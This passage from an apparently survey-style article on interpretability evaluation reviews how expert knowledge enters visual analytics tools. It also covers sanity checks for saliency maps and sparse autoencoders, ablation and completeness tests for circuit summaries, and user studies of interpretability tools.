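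**Labelling.** In 36 systems, such as ConceptExtract, users add or correct labels. Of these, 89% report actions in the tool, compared with 52.5% for steering development. A higher share is expected because labelling an example is itself an action.

Forty systems deal with text. In some of them, users change the model's output by rewriting the prompt, without changing the model itself.

In 23 systems, users learn from the display but make changes in another program, usually by setting parameters, writing code or entering data. Xing and colleagues see this partly as a gap in the tools, but suggest that some developers may prefer to write code.

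The remaining pathway, explanation only, consists of the 28 systems with no reported action. Their users may still have changed a model after the study ended.

The survey shows what researchers build, but provides much less evidence about whether expert knowledge improves models. Xing and colleagues inferred the knowledge from the displays, controls and actions that each paper describes. A user who changes a training setting counts as having added knowledge whether the model gets better or worse. Authors also have more reason to publish a case in which the user's idea worked. The survey doesn't compare models built with these tools to models built without them, so its results aren't the "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics that Xing and colleagues claim. Many of the systems also help people tune a model without interpreting its units, so the 60.3% isn't a success rate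 for interpretation.

### What people expect to see

Experts can overlook concepts they don't expect. In *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) used an image generator to search for concepts that matter to a classifier. Their program starts from a word, generates two sets of images, and adjusts the generator towards the set with the higher TCAV score. For GoogLeNet's "zebra" class, it produced concepts from the words "stripes", "running" and "mud".

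The researchers showed 19 machine-learning engineers three concepts, "stripes", "mud" and "running", and asked which ones the network used to recognise a zebra. They didn't tell the engineers that the search had identified all three as relevant. Every engineer chose "stripes" and some chose "mud", but most missed "running". After seeing which parts of a photograph matched each concept, 18 of the 19 said the explanation helped them understand the network, and 16 said it gave them new insights.

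The "running" images mainly showed trees, and the matching areas of the photograph were in the background. Some engineers might have recognised the concept if it had been named "trees", so their answers don't necessarily show that they thought about the animal and forgot the background. The study also included no false concepts, so an engineer who ticked every box would have got a perfect score. It therefore measures how often engineers miss real concepts, but not how often they accept false ones.

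A larger survey by the same team suggests that training helps only partly. Fifty people each looked at ten classes and judged whether a network might have learned certain concepts. Some concepts were fragments of photographs from the class, and others came from the image generator.

| Participants | Fragments not recognised as relevant | Generated concepts not recognised as relevant |
|---|---|---|
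| General public | 6.5% | 91.5% |
| Computer science graduates | 10.5% | 65.5% |

The graduates, who knew about explainability methods, recognised more of the generated concepts but still missed about two thirds. The fragments were easier to recognise because a piece of a zebra still looks like part of a zebra. Taparia and colleagues take the missed concepts as evidence that networks learn concepts people wouldn't think of. That is plausible, but their program changes the images to raise the TCAV score, so some images may affect the network without showing anything a person would call a concept.

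The same problem affects searching by concept. An expert who starts from a ranked list will at least see the unexpected units, but expectations can still influence how the expert names them. DeepMiner's survey asked experts how each phenomenon related to breast cancer, which may have encouraged them to look for signs of cancer. In Park and colleagues' test of automatic groups, people found common themes even among random channels. Adding random sets of patches to DeepMiner's survey would have shown how often the experts named things that weren't there.

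Familiar words can also hide differences between units. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 features that people had labelled in an earlier project and finds only 235 different labels. One label, "plural nouns", covers 101 features in 18 layers of two language models. Some repetition is reasonable, because several features can have the same role and an analyst may want to merge them. But an analyst can't tell from the label alone whether two of the 101 features are duplicates or respond to different kinds of plural. For 70 of the 722 features, the labellers added a qualifying note, which is lost if a tool keeps only the short label.

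### Do analysts agree?

There is little evidence on how expert knowledge enters the analysis, and most of it concerns judging explanations rather than writing them. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of explanations of 40 SAE features on a five-point scale. Their ratings were within one point of each other 92.5% of the time. They also classified the relation between each feature's input and output as "Equivalent", "Shift" or "Break", and agreed on 28 of the 40 features (70%).

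Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers' kappa was 0.576, which implies that they would have agreed on about 29% of the features by chance alone. For plausibility, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily was 0.841. The researchers agreed well on whether an explanation sounded right, but less well on what kind of feature they were looking at. Both read the same explanations, and two people who had to name the features from scratch would probably agree less often.

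*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) describes a way to compare the labels that two annotators independently give the same unit. A language model judges whether the labels are the same, compatible or different, or whether one of them is uninformative. "Compatible" covers cases such as "dogs" and "poodles", where one label is narrower than the other. This is more useful than a yes or no, because the analyst can resolve many compatible pairs by choosing the right level of detail. But the model is given only the labels and short summaries of the evidence, so if both annotators make the same mistake, as two radiologists with similar training easily could, it will report agreement.

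Tools can also make an expert's judgement easier to question by recording the evidence for it. ConceptExtract partly does this by keeping the positive and negative patches behind each named concept. A colleague who doubts the name "shadow" can look at the patches and add a dark road surface as a negative example. If a unit has only a name, the colleague has much less evidence to check. It would also help to save each expert's label before showing it to the others, and to record when someone found a unit unrecognisable. DeepMiner's count of 45 named units would be more informative with those records.

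A neuron's description is easier to challenge when experts use it to predict what will activate the neuron. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the description of a neuron and a passage of text, then judged whether the passage would activate the neuron. Their averaged answer was correct for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three cases, the passage activated the neuron although the averaged answer predicted that it wouldn't. This suggests that some descriptions were too narrow, which an analyst could correct by adding the missed cases. The averages don't show how well a single expert would do. The researchers also chose the neurons from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the test left out the descriptions most likely to be wrong.

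## Testing a summary before relying on it

Asking people to predict what will activate a neuron is a good test of the neuron's description. A summary also makes claims about what its units do and how much of the output they account for, and these need tests of their own. An analyst can run five checks, starting with the cheapest:

| Check | The summary fails if |
|---|---|
| Predict activation on new inputs | A unit often activates on inputs that don't fit its description, or stays inactive on inputs that do |
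| Remove or steer a group | The output doesn't change as expected, or a comparable random group changes it as much |
| Measure what is left out | The units in the summary account for too little of the output to answer the analyst's question |
| Repeat with another score, dataset or set of features | The conclusion changes, and not just the list of units |
| Try a rival summary | The rival does as well on the same tests but leads to a different conclusion |

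A summary that fails the first check may only need better names, so it makes sense to correct those before experimenting on the model.

### Predicting activation, including near misses

Suppose an analyst names a feature "earthquakes" because nearly all its strongest examples are earthquake reports. To test the name, the analyst collects 10,000 new passages and asks a colleague who hasn't seen the activations to mark the ones about earthquakes (the numbers are invented):

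| Activation | Passages | About earthquakes | About something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Mid-range | 450 | 72 | 378 |
| None | 9,500 | 30 | 9,470 |

The name fits 96% of the strong passages but only 16% of the mid-range ones. Precision is the share of earthquake passages that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that are about earthquakes.

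$$\text{precision} = \frac{48 + 72}{48 + 72 + 30} = 80\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{48 + 72}{50 + 450} = 24\%$$

The name is too narrow. The analyst reads the mid-range passages, finds trembling hands and rattling windows, and changes the name to "shaking". If 460 of the 500 activating passages and 40 of the non-activating passages mention shaking, precision and recall both rise to 92%.

An easy test, with 50 strongly activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, would have missed the problem because the name "earthquakes" would be right about 98% of the time. The name would be right only about 62% of the time with 50 passages drawn from all the activating ones. The test should therefore include mid-range passages and near misses, such as an article on earthquake insurance, which fits the original name but describes no shaking.

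Some neurons have several meanings, so no single description fits them. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes vague descriptions to the habit of writing only one for such a neuron. Its program first writes broad descriptions to improve recall, then splits them into separate meanings and refines each one against the neuron's activations to improve precision.

Tigges and colleagues use four tests on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their descriptions come from language-model agents that run experiments on each neuron.

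The judge model reached 95% accuracy on the detection test. That test uses random text for its comparison passages, so it is closer to the easy test above than to a test with near misses.

Mode classification tests descriptions of neurons that have more than one role. Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activations into modes, each with its own role, based on which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output. A description passes if it is good enough to tell which mode an activation belongs to. The researchers give no score for this test in their headline results, but they report that most neurons have a single mode or one that is far more important than the rest.

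In the simulation test, a model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers remove the neuron, which raises the network's error, then put the predicted activations in its place and measure how much of the increase this reverses. The simulations reversed 73% of the increase that could be reversed. For example, if removing a neuron raised the error by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was reversible, a typical simulation would reverse about 0.006. The 73% figure covers only strong activations.

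In input synthesis, a model uses the description to write text that should activate the neuron. The new text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to. But text about earthquakes would also activate the "shaking" feature, so input synthesis can't reveal that a name is too narrow.

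Mid-range passages can matter even though neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations, because "extreme" included activations above the 97th percentile. In the earthquake example, the top 3% would be 300 passages, and 250 of them would be mid-range.

In image networks, a channel's name may come from a feature visualisation instead of real photographs. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that a unit's visualisation showed an unrelated picture while its response to ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. They also found that much of an unaltered network processes visualisations differently from natural images. A clear visualisation therefore doesn't prove that a channel's name is right. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that a strange one doesn't prove the channel is meaningless either, so the analyst should test the name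 on photographs in both cases.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it tested many places in the brain without correcting for chance matches. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar false result with BERT, an older language model from Google. They gave it random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of its activity still correlated with whether a review was positive.

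The best-known test of this kind is for saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change as its weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer, did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

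A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the answers, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit in a picture of a zero. In the first test, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. The pattern of positive and negative scores had already changed completely, but someone judging the map by eye could have missed the change.

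*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the verdict on Guided Backpropagation less clear by showing that the test result depends on the images. The researchers used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network differed from those for a random network. With one object on an empty background, almost any map will outline the object, so the original test may have been unfair to some methods. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier.

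SAEs have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. To score an automated description of a feature, they asked a language model whether the words highlighted in a passage were ones that activated the feature. The trained and random versions of the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) scored about the same, though the gap was larger in small models. Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as those from trained models did. The descriptions were therefore probably accurate, but they described the text more than anything the model had learned.

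Some other scores better distinguish trained models from untrained ones. *SAEBench* (2025) compares SAEs from trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs from the trained version scored clearly higher on detecting known concepts with a few features, but only slightly higher on automated descriptions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and instead fixed parts of the SAE at random values. They report that these SAEs score nearly as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.87 against 0.90 on automated descriptions. But most of the close scores come from a version whose feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves room for learning. With completely fixed directions, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variation in activity, compared with 85% for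 the fully trained version. The experiment shows that partly random features can do well on common measures, but it doesn't show that training adds nothing.

An analyst with access to the weights can run the same tool on a copy of the model with randomised weights. If the descriptions score as well on that copy, the score is not evidence about what the original model learned. Randomising a single block of layers shows whether the finding depends on that block.

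### Removing or steering the group

The second check is causal. If the summary contains a "shaking" group that makes the model more likely to write "quake", removing the group should make that word less likely and strengthening the group should make it more likely. Neither change should have much effect on unrelated answers.

The analyst can also replace the group's activations with those from a second prompt instead of setting them to zero. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) study a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words, and then "A B C", and should continue with "D". In the second prompt, they replace the repeated "A B C" with random words, so there is nothing to copy. Moving a part's activations from the second prompt into the first shows whether that part is necessary for copying, and moving them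 from the first into the second shows whether it is enough to restore copying.

The features removed for comparison should come from the same layers as the tested group and have similar activations. Suppose that removing ten "shaking" features lowers the probability of "quake" from 60% to 35% (again with invented numbers). Removing ten unmatched random features lowers it only to 59%, which makes the effect look very specific to the "shaking" group. But if removing ten matched random features lowers it to 42%, most of the drop could come from removing that much activity of any kind. The analyst should try removing perhaps a hundred matched groups, one at a time. If twenty of the removals lower the probability to 35% or less, the summary fails this check.

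Matching matters because attribution tends to select unusual units. In *do we need sparsity afterall*, an informal experiment, the neurons with the most influence on the output had peak activations about 93% higher than average, so a random group of the same size would usually have lower peak activations.

The RAVEL test checks for side effects as well as the intended change. For a statement such as "Paris is in France", the tester replaces some of the feature activations for Paris with those for Tokyo. The model's output should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on this test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained SAEs. The random SAEs may score this well because the test trains a program to choose which features to replace, and with 73,728 to choose from,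 some combination is likely to work fairly well. An analyst who has tried many groups of features should therefore confirm the effect on prompts that weren't used to choose the group.

A group that matters can also fail the removal test because other units make up for its loss. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination. If removal has no effect, the analyst can test whether the group is enough on its own, or remove it together with the suspected backup.

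If removing a group stops the model from giving an answer, the group affects that answer, but the model may still contain the information. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Steering can show that a reasonable-sounding name for a group is misleading, as it did with some of ADAG's automatic groups. The analyst should then name the group for its effect or give it separate names for what activates it and what it does.

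### Measuring what the summary leaves out

A group of parts can pass the removal test and still account for little of the output. For the third check, the analyst keeps the parts named in the summary, replaces all other activations with their averages or with their values from a second prompt, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

If the summary uses arrows to show connections, the test should cover them too. Suppose one part of the network sends signals to 100 others, and the summary includes three of these connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most studies would keep all 100 during the test, which is called source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the three. In their experiments, source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a diagram can look almost complete when its arrows explain very little.

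Even the successful circuits are too large to read. For Pythia-410m, the program kept 4.3% of 80,581 connections, or about 3,500. Someone still has to group and name these connections, which can introduce further errors.

One way to measure those errors is to replace part of the model with predictions based on the descriptions. EleutherAI's *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* did this for one layer, using a language model to predict each unit's activations from its description. This raised the original model's loss about as much as setting the layer's output to zero did. The same experiment with SAE features gave similar results.

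This result may not conflict with the 73% that Tigges and colleagues report, because the tests are very different. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the damage from removing a neuron was repaired, and only for strong activations. EleutherAI replaced a whole layer, where errors from many units add up and the simulator can do damage by activating a unit that should be inactive. The descriptions may also have improved. For now, it seems reasonable to trust a good description of one unit's strong activations, but not to assume that a list of such descriptions explains a layer.

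A summary may also explain much of the variation in a network's activity and still use the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is worrying for an auditor, who may care most about a feature that is active only in rare and dangerous situations.

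The percentage of a model's preference that a summary must explain depends on how the summary will be used. A summary that explains half of a model's preference for one answer can still help an engineer find a bug. But it can't show that the model has no hidden reason for the answer, since that reason could be in the unexplained half.

### Repeating the analysis with other data and scores

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron. Sentences from one dataset suggested a simple concept, but sentences from another suggested a different one. Each dataset contained only a narrow range of English, so the similarity among the neuron's top sentences came partly from the dataset.

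Shone and Dunlap cite this as one of the results that led researchers away from neurons. They avoid part of the problem by checking what a neuron adds to the output. Input synthesis also helps, since the test text doesn't come from a fixed dataset. But the original warning still applies to any name based on the top examples from one source. For the earthquake feature, an analyst could compare news, fiction and technical manuals.

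A different list of units doesn't necessarily mean the summary has failed. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the copying task in five Pythia models, using four bands of word frequency, from common to rare, and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped with words from the others, so these differences don't show that the models copy rare words in a separate way. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

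To check that their method could find a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The method detected the difference in six of these networks, which did use separate parts for the two tasks. The result on word frequency is therefore convincing at the level they tested, though the method could have missed very small differences or differences within a single part.

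The analyst should test the first summary on the second dataset instead of just comparing the lists. Running the search several times and keeping only what appears in most runs also removes some accidental choices.

Changing the score can have a larger effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the output, with EAP-IG, which ranks them by gradient. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2–15%. The researchers suggest that ranking each connection separately can produce a set that doesn't join up. If a second score gives a different summary, the analyst should run the removal and completeness checks on both summaries, because one of the scores may have failed.

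Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are sensitive to their settings and random starting weights, so a second SAE trained on the same model may not contain the feature in the summary. The analyst can look in the second SAE for features that are active on the same inputs and check whether steering them has the same effect. If there are none, the summary should not present the original feature as a basic part of the model.

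### Trying a rival summary

Sometimes several explanations pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

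The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each one's steps. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, even when they changed the neurons' activations and compared the effects. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. It fell when the network learned several tasks at once.

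A large language model learns far more than one task, so we can't infer much from these counts about how many explanations it would allow. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their 75 circuits as evidence that the problem extends to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is true of the wiring, but their circuits all appear to do the same computation, whereas the rival explanations in the tiny network involve different steps. Differences in wiring are mostly harmless to an analyst who wants to know how the model copies a word, but differences in the steps could change the answer.

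The practical way to compare rival summaries is to find a case where their predictions differ. Suppose "sudden movement" fits the earthquake feature about as well as "shaking" on the 10,000 passages. The analyst can try passages about a cat leaping off a table (sudden movement without shaking) and a phone vibrating steadily (shaking without much sudden movement). Similarly, a passage that calls a factory a plant can test whether the "plant" feature responds to the word or the concept. To compare rival accounts of a computation, the analyst needs an intervention that should change the output under one account but not the other.

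If no available test can distinguish between two rival summaries, an engineer who only wants to predict or steer the model can use the simpler one, but a researcher who claims to know how the model reaches its answer should report both.

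## What studies of users show

An analyst can check a summary against the model, but the check doesn't show whether the tool helped to produce the summary. A plain list of units, or an hour spent reading the model's mistakes, might have led to the same one. To find out, researchers have to study people using the tools. They can measure four outcomes, illustrated here with a classifier that recognises lighthouses:

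| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Liking the tool | The analyst says the display was clear and useful |
| Completing a task | The analyst finds a channel that responds to the sea |
| Predicting the model | The analyst foresees that the classifier will miss a lighthouse in a field |
| Improving a model or a decision | The analyst adds inland lighthouses to the training data, and the classifier misses fewer of them |

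A tool that succeeds on one outcome may not succeed on another. Users can enjoy a tool and learn nothing from it, or complete a task that its makers chose because the tool handles it well. An auditor mainly needs to predict the model's behavior, and an engineer needs to improve the model, but most of the evidence is about whether users like a tool or can complete tasks with it.

### Liking the tool

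Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz, their tool for finding features that match a typed concept, on 12 computer science students. All of them had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a subject of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the tool from 1 to 5.

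The average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Of the 120 individual ratings, 116 were 4s or 5s and the other four were 3s. It is hard to tell from such uniform ratings which parts of the tool work best. The students also had no other tool to compare it with, and might have rated an ordinary search page just as highly.

Li and colleagues don't report how well the students did on the set task. It would be hard to score, because many features may relate to negative emotions and nobody knows which is the best match. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to show anything meaningful, and that the map didn't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Another pointed out that users need to know what kinds of concept early and late layers hold before they can choose a layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might struggle more, and that guided tasks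 may not reflect real research.

Kerrigan and colleagues interviewed five PhD students about SAEfarer, which ranks features by a classifier's predictions and errors. The students all worked on interpretability or explainability. In two-hour video calls, they practised with the tool and then spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier. They liked the rankings, although some had trouble working out how to sort by error rate.

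Many of the users' complaints were about missing context. The short extracts sometimes didn't show enough of an article to make the concept clear. When a user copied an extract into the box for testing new text, the feature could activate differently because the rest of the article was missing. An analyst who didn't know this might reject a correct name for the feature.

Most of the students also wanted to see every feature that is active on a given text, and one wanted to find groups of features that activate together and are associated with errors. Both requests are for help with grouping, which SAEfarer leaves to the user. Some students doubted the SAEs because certain features had no clear meaning. One said the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs". A sample of five people is too small to show how common these problems are, but the complaints are specific enough for the developers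 to act on.

### Completing a task

Studies with a comparison group are less favorable to the tools. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two tools for people with no formal background in AI. PatchLens shows a grid for each prompt, and each cell gives the word closest to the model's internal state at one token and layer. The user can drag a cell from one grid to another, which copies that activation into the model's run on the second prompt. For example, copying a cell from a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower into the same prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The other tool, Transformer Explainer, is an interactive tutorial on the parts of a language model.

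The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, then asked 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text. The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the result is inconclusive. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Leaving out that question narrows the gap from 1.22 to 0.91.

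The groups differed much more in how they used the tools. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Many reused a form of question from the tutorial. One person adapted an example that began "Earlier I told you my favorite color" into a prompt about a favourite kind of pet.

This difference in behaviour is large, but PatchLens encourages users to write their own prompts more than Transformer Explainer does. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one of your own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. The experiment therefore shows that people will write their own prompts when a tool encourages them to, but not that doing so improves their understanding.

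Self-ratings wouldn't have been a good substitute for the quiz. The PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5) but answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Both gaps could be due to chance.

An earlier workshop by the same team was closer to an analyst's work. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used a notebook version of the technique on questions of their own, and nine of the ten who finished found something that looked interesting. One student tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student didn't know how to draw a firm conclusion about the model from this. Others also found it easy to write single prompts but hard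 to design an experiment that would support a general claim. An analyst who turns observations about single units into a summary has the same difficulty.

The largest study is about reading charts. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed 546 people charts of how much each fact about a house, such as its number of rooms, raised or lowered its predicted price. SHAP is a common method for calculating these contributions, which add up to the difference between the prediction and the average price. A bar chart shows each contribution as a separate bar. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average to the prediction. A force plot sets the positive and negative contributions against each other along one line.

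Each person answered nine questions about each of two charts, covering which facts mattered most, whether a fact raised or lowered the price, and what two facts contributed together. Waterfall plots emphasise combined contributions, but people did about as well with bar charts. They seemed to do worse with force plots, especially if they saw one first. The researchers ran the study with 267 people, then repeated it with 279 others and redesigned charts, and the results changed little. People who reported knowing more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly less accurately.

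This result is a good reason for a tool that ranks units by attribution to start with plain bars. But participants could read every answer off the chart, so the study doesn't show whether anyone understood the model. It also used a table of facts about houses rather than a network's internal units, which are harder to interpret because the analyst has to work out what each one means.

Knowledge of the method behind a display may matter more than its design. *Model Literacy* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 university students on two methods for drawing many-dimensional data as a flat map. The students answered questions about how each method works and then used its maps to answer questions about the data. Those who knew more about a method tended to read its maps more accurately. The link was stronger for PCA, whose axes are weighted sums of the original measurements, than for t-SNE,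 which, like UMAP, is designed to keep similar points together. This is only a correlation, and able students may do well on both kinds of question. It still suggests that a study of feature maps should measure what participants already know. Otherwise, researchers could blame the tool when participants misunderstand distances on the map, or credit it for what participants had learned elsewhere.

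### Predicting the model

Asking people for predictions is a better test of understanding because researchers can check the answers against the network. The earliest studies of this kind concern single units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski and colleagues showed people pictures that strongly activate a channel and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. People were right 82% of the time when the reference pictures were feature visualisations, and 65% when they saw only one visualisation (guessing would give 50%). They were more accurate with real photographs in both cases, and also faster and more confident. This was true of both experts and lay people.

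Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues followed this up in 2021 by testing causal understanding, asking people which of two patches would change a unit's activation more when covered. Feature visualisations helped, but not substantially more than real photographs. For the analyst, both studies support putting real examples first and treating feature visualisations as an extra.

These experiments show that people can learn what activates a unit, but the pictures they saw presented evidence that had already been selected. Naming a unit and then predicting its activity takes longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people looked at five photographs for each of two SAE features and wrote down what each feature responded to. They then predicted how strongly it would respond to parts of other images. The researchers chose features with familiar subjects, tree branches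 and bodies of water, and limited the study to two because these took 25 minutes on average. At that pace, checking the roughly 34 features that people group in a typical prompt attribution graph would take about seven hours.

Predicting what a whole model will do is harder still. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each, they could study 12 similar photographs and see whether the classifier had got them right. Half also saw saliency maps for those examples. Participants earned a £0.50 bonus for each correct prediction.

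People with saliency maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). That is less than one extra correct answer in 14. People with the maps mentioned the highlighted details more often when explaining their predictions, so the maps did affect what they noticed. But knowing about a detail such as an ear apparently wasn't enough to tell when the classifier would fail. The maps highlight pixels rather than internal units, so the result doesn't show whether a summary of channels would help more. A study of summaries would still need the same outcome measure and the same kind of comparison group.

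### Improving a model or a decision

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested whether a display of a model's internal activity helps people make better choices. They asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing a system prompt, the instructions that set its behaviour. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart showing predictions for traits such as empathy, honesty and toxicity. To predict empathy, for example, the researchers found the direction in the model's activity that separates empathetic answers from unempathetic ones, and measured how far the system prompt moved the activity in that direction.

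People rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7, but it didn't noticeably change what they did. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the group without the chart, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar predicted traits. The task may have been too easy to show a benefit. Both groups were very satisfied with their chatbots (6.21 and 5.97 out of 7), and they had only ten minutes to chat and make changes.

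People who had seen the chart reported more trust in the chatbot at the end of the session than those who hadn't, at 5.60 against 5.13 (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because the same group had reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change during the session didn't differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.437). The researchers also made ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. Even if the chart had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05.

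More trust isn't necessarily an improvement. The chart's score for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, did not reliably match how much hallucination a prompt asked for, so someone reassured by the score could end up trusting a chatbot that invents facts. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting words made people trust a model's predictions more, even when the highlighted words were random.

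The study also doesn't show whether the chart improved participants' predictions. Before seeing it, participants estimated their chatbot's traits, and their estimates differed systematically from the chart's scores on 11 of 15 traits. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how confident they were in predicting unintended behaviour, but didn't ask them to estimate the traits again. A second set of estimates, checked against the chatbots' behaviour, would have answered the question.

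Evidence about improved models comes mostly from case studies. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including those on ActiVis, Summit and NeuroCartography:

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| An action that someone actually took because of an insight | 27 |
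| An action taken by an expert rather than only by the authors | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model or its development | 19 |
| A measure of how well users performed | 8 |

Nearly two thirds of the papers give no concrete evidence that the tool improved a model. Subramonyam and Hullman argue that a successful case study shows only that a tool can help at least once. Showing that it usually helps would take many more cases and a comparison with what experts do without it. They also found that some teams evaluated a tool with the same few experts who had helped design it, and that many used well-known datasets whose patterns researchers already knew. A tool that does well on such datasets may still be poor at finding new patterns.

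Newer reviews don't suggest this has changed much. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, reviewed 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies, 32% used interviews and fewer than 7% ran experiments. Preliminary figures for later years look similar. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 (0.7%) with any kind of human study. That figure is probably somewhat too low, because they identified candidates by keyword and would have missed studies described in other terms. Also, many explainability papers propose mathematical methods and don't claim to help a particular user.

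Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, list 11 interfaces to the internal activity of models, only three of them for lay users. They also note that older kinds of explanation can affect people's trust and experience but often barely change how well people do a task or how much they over-rely on a model. The results for Neural Transparency fit this pattern.

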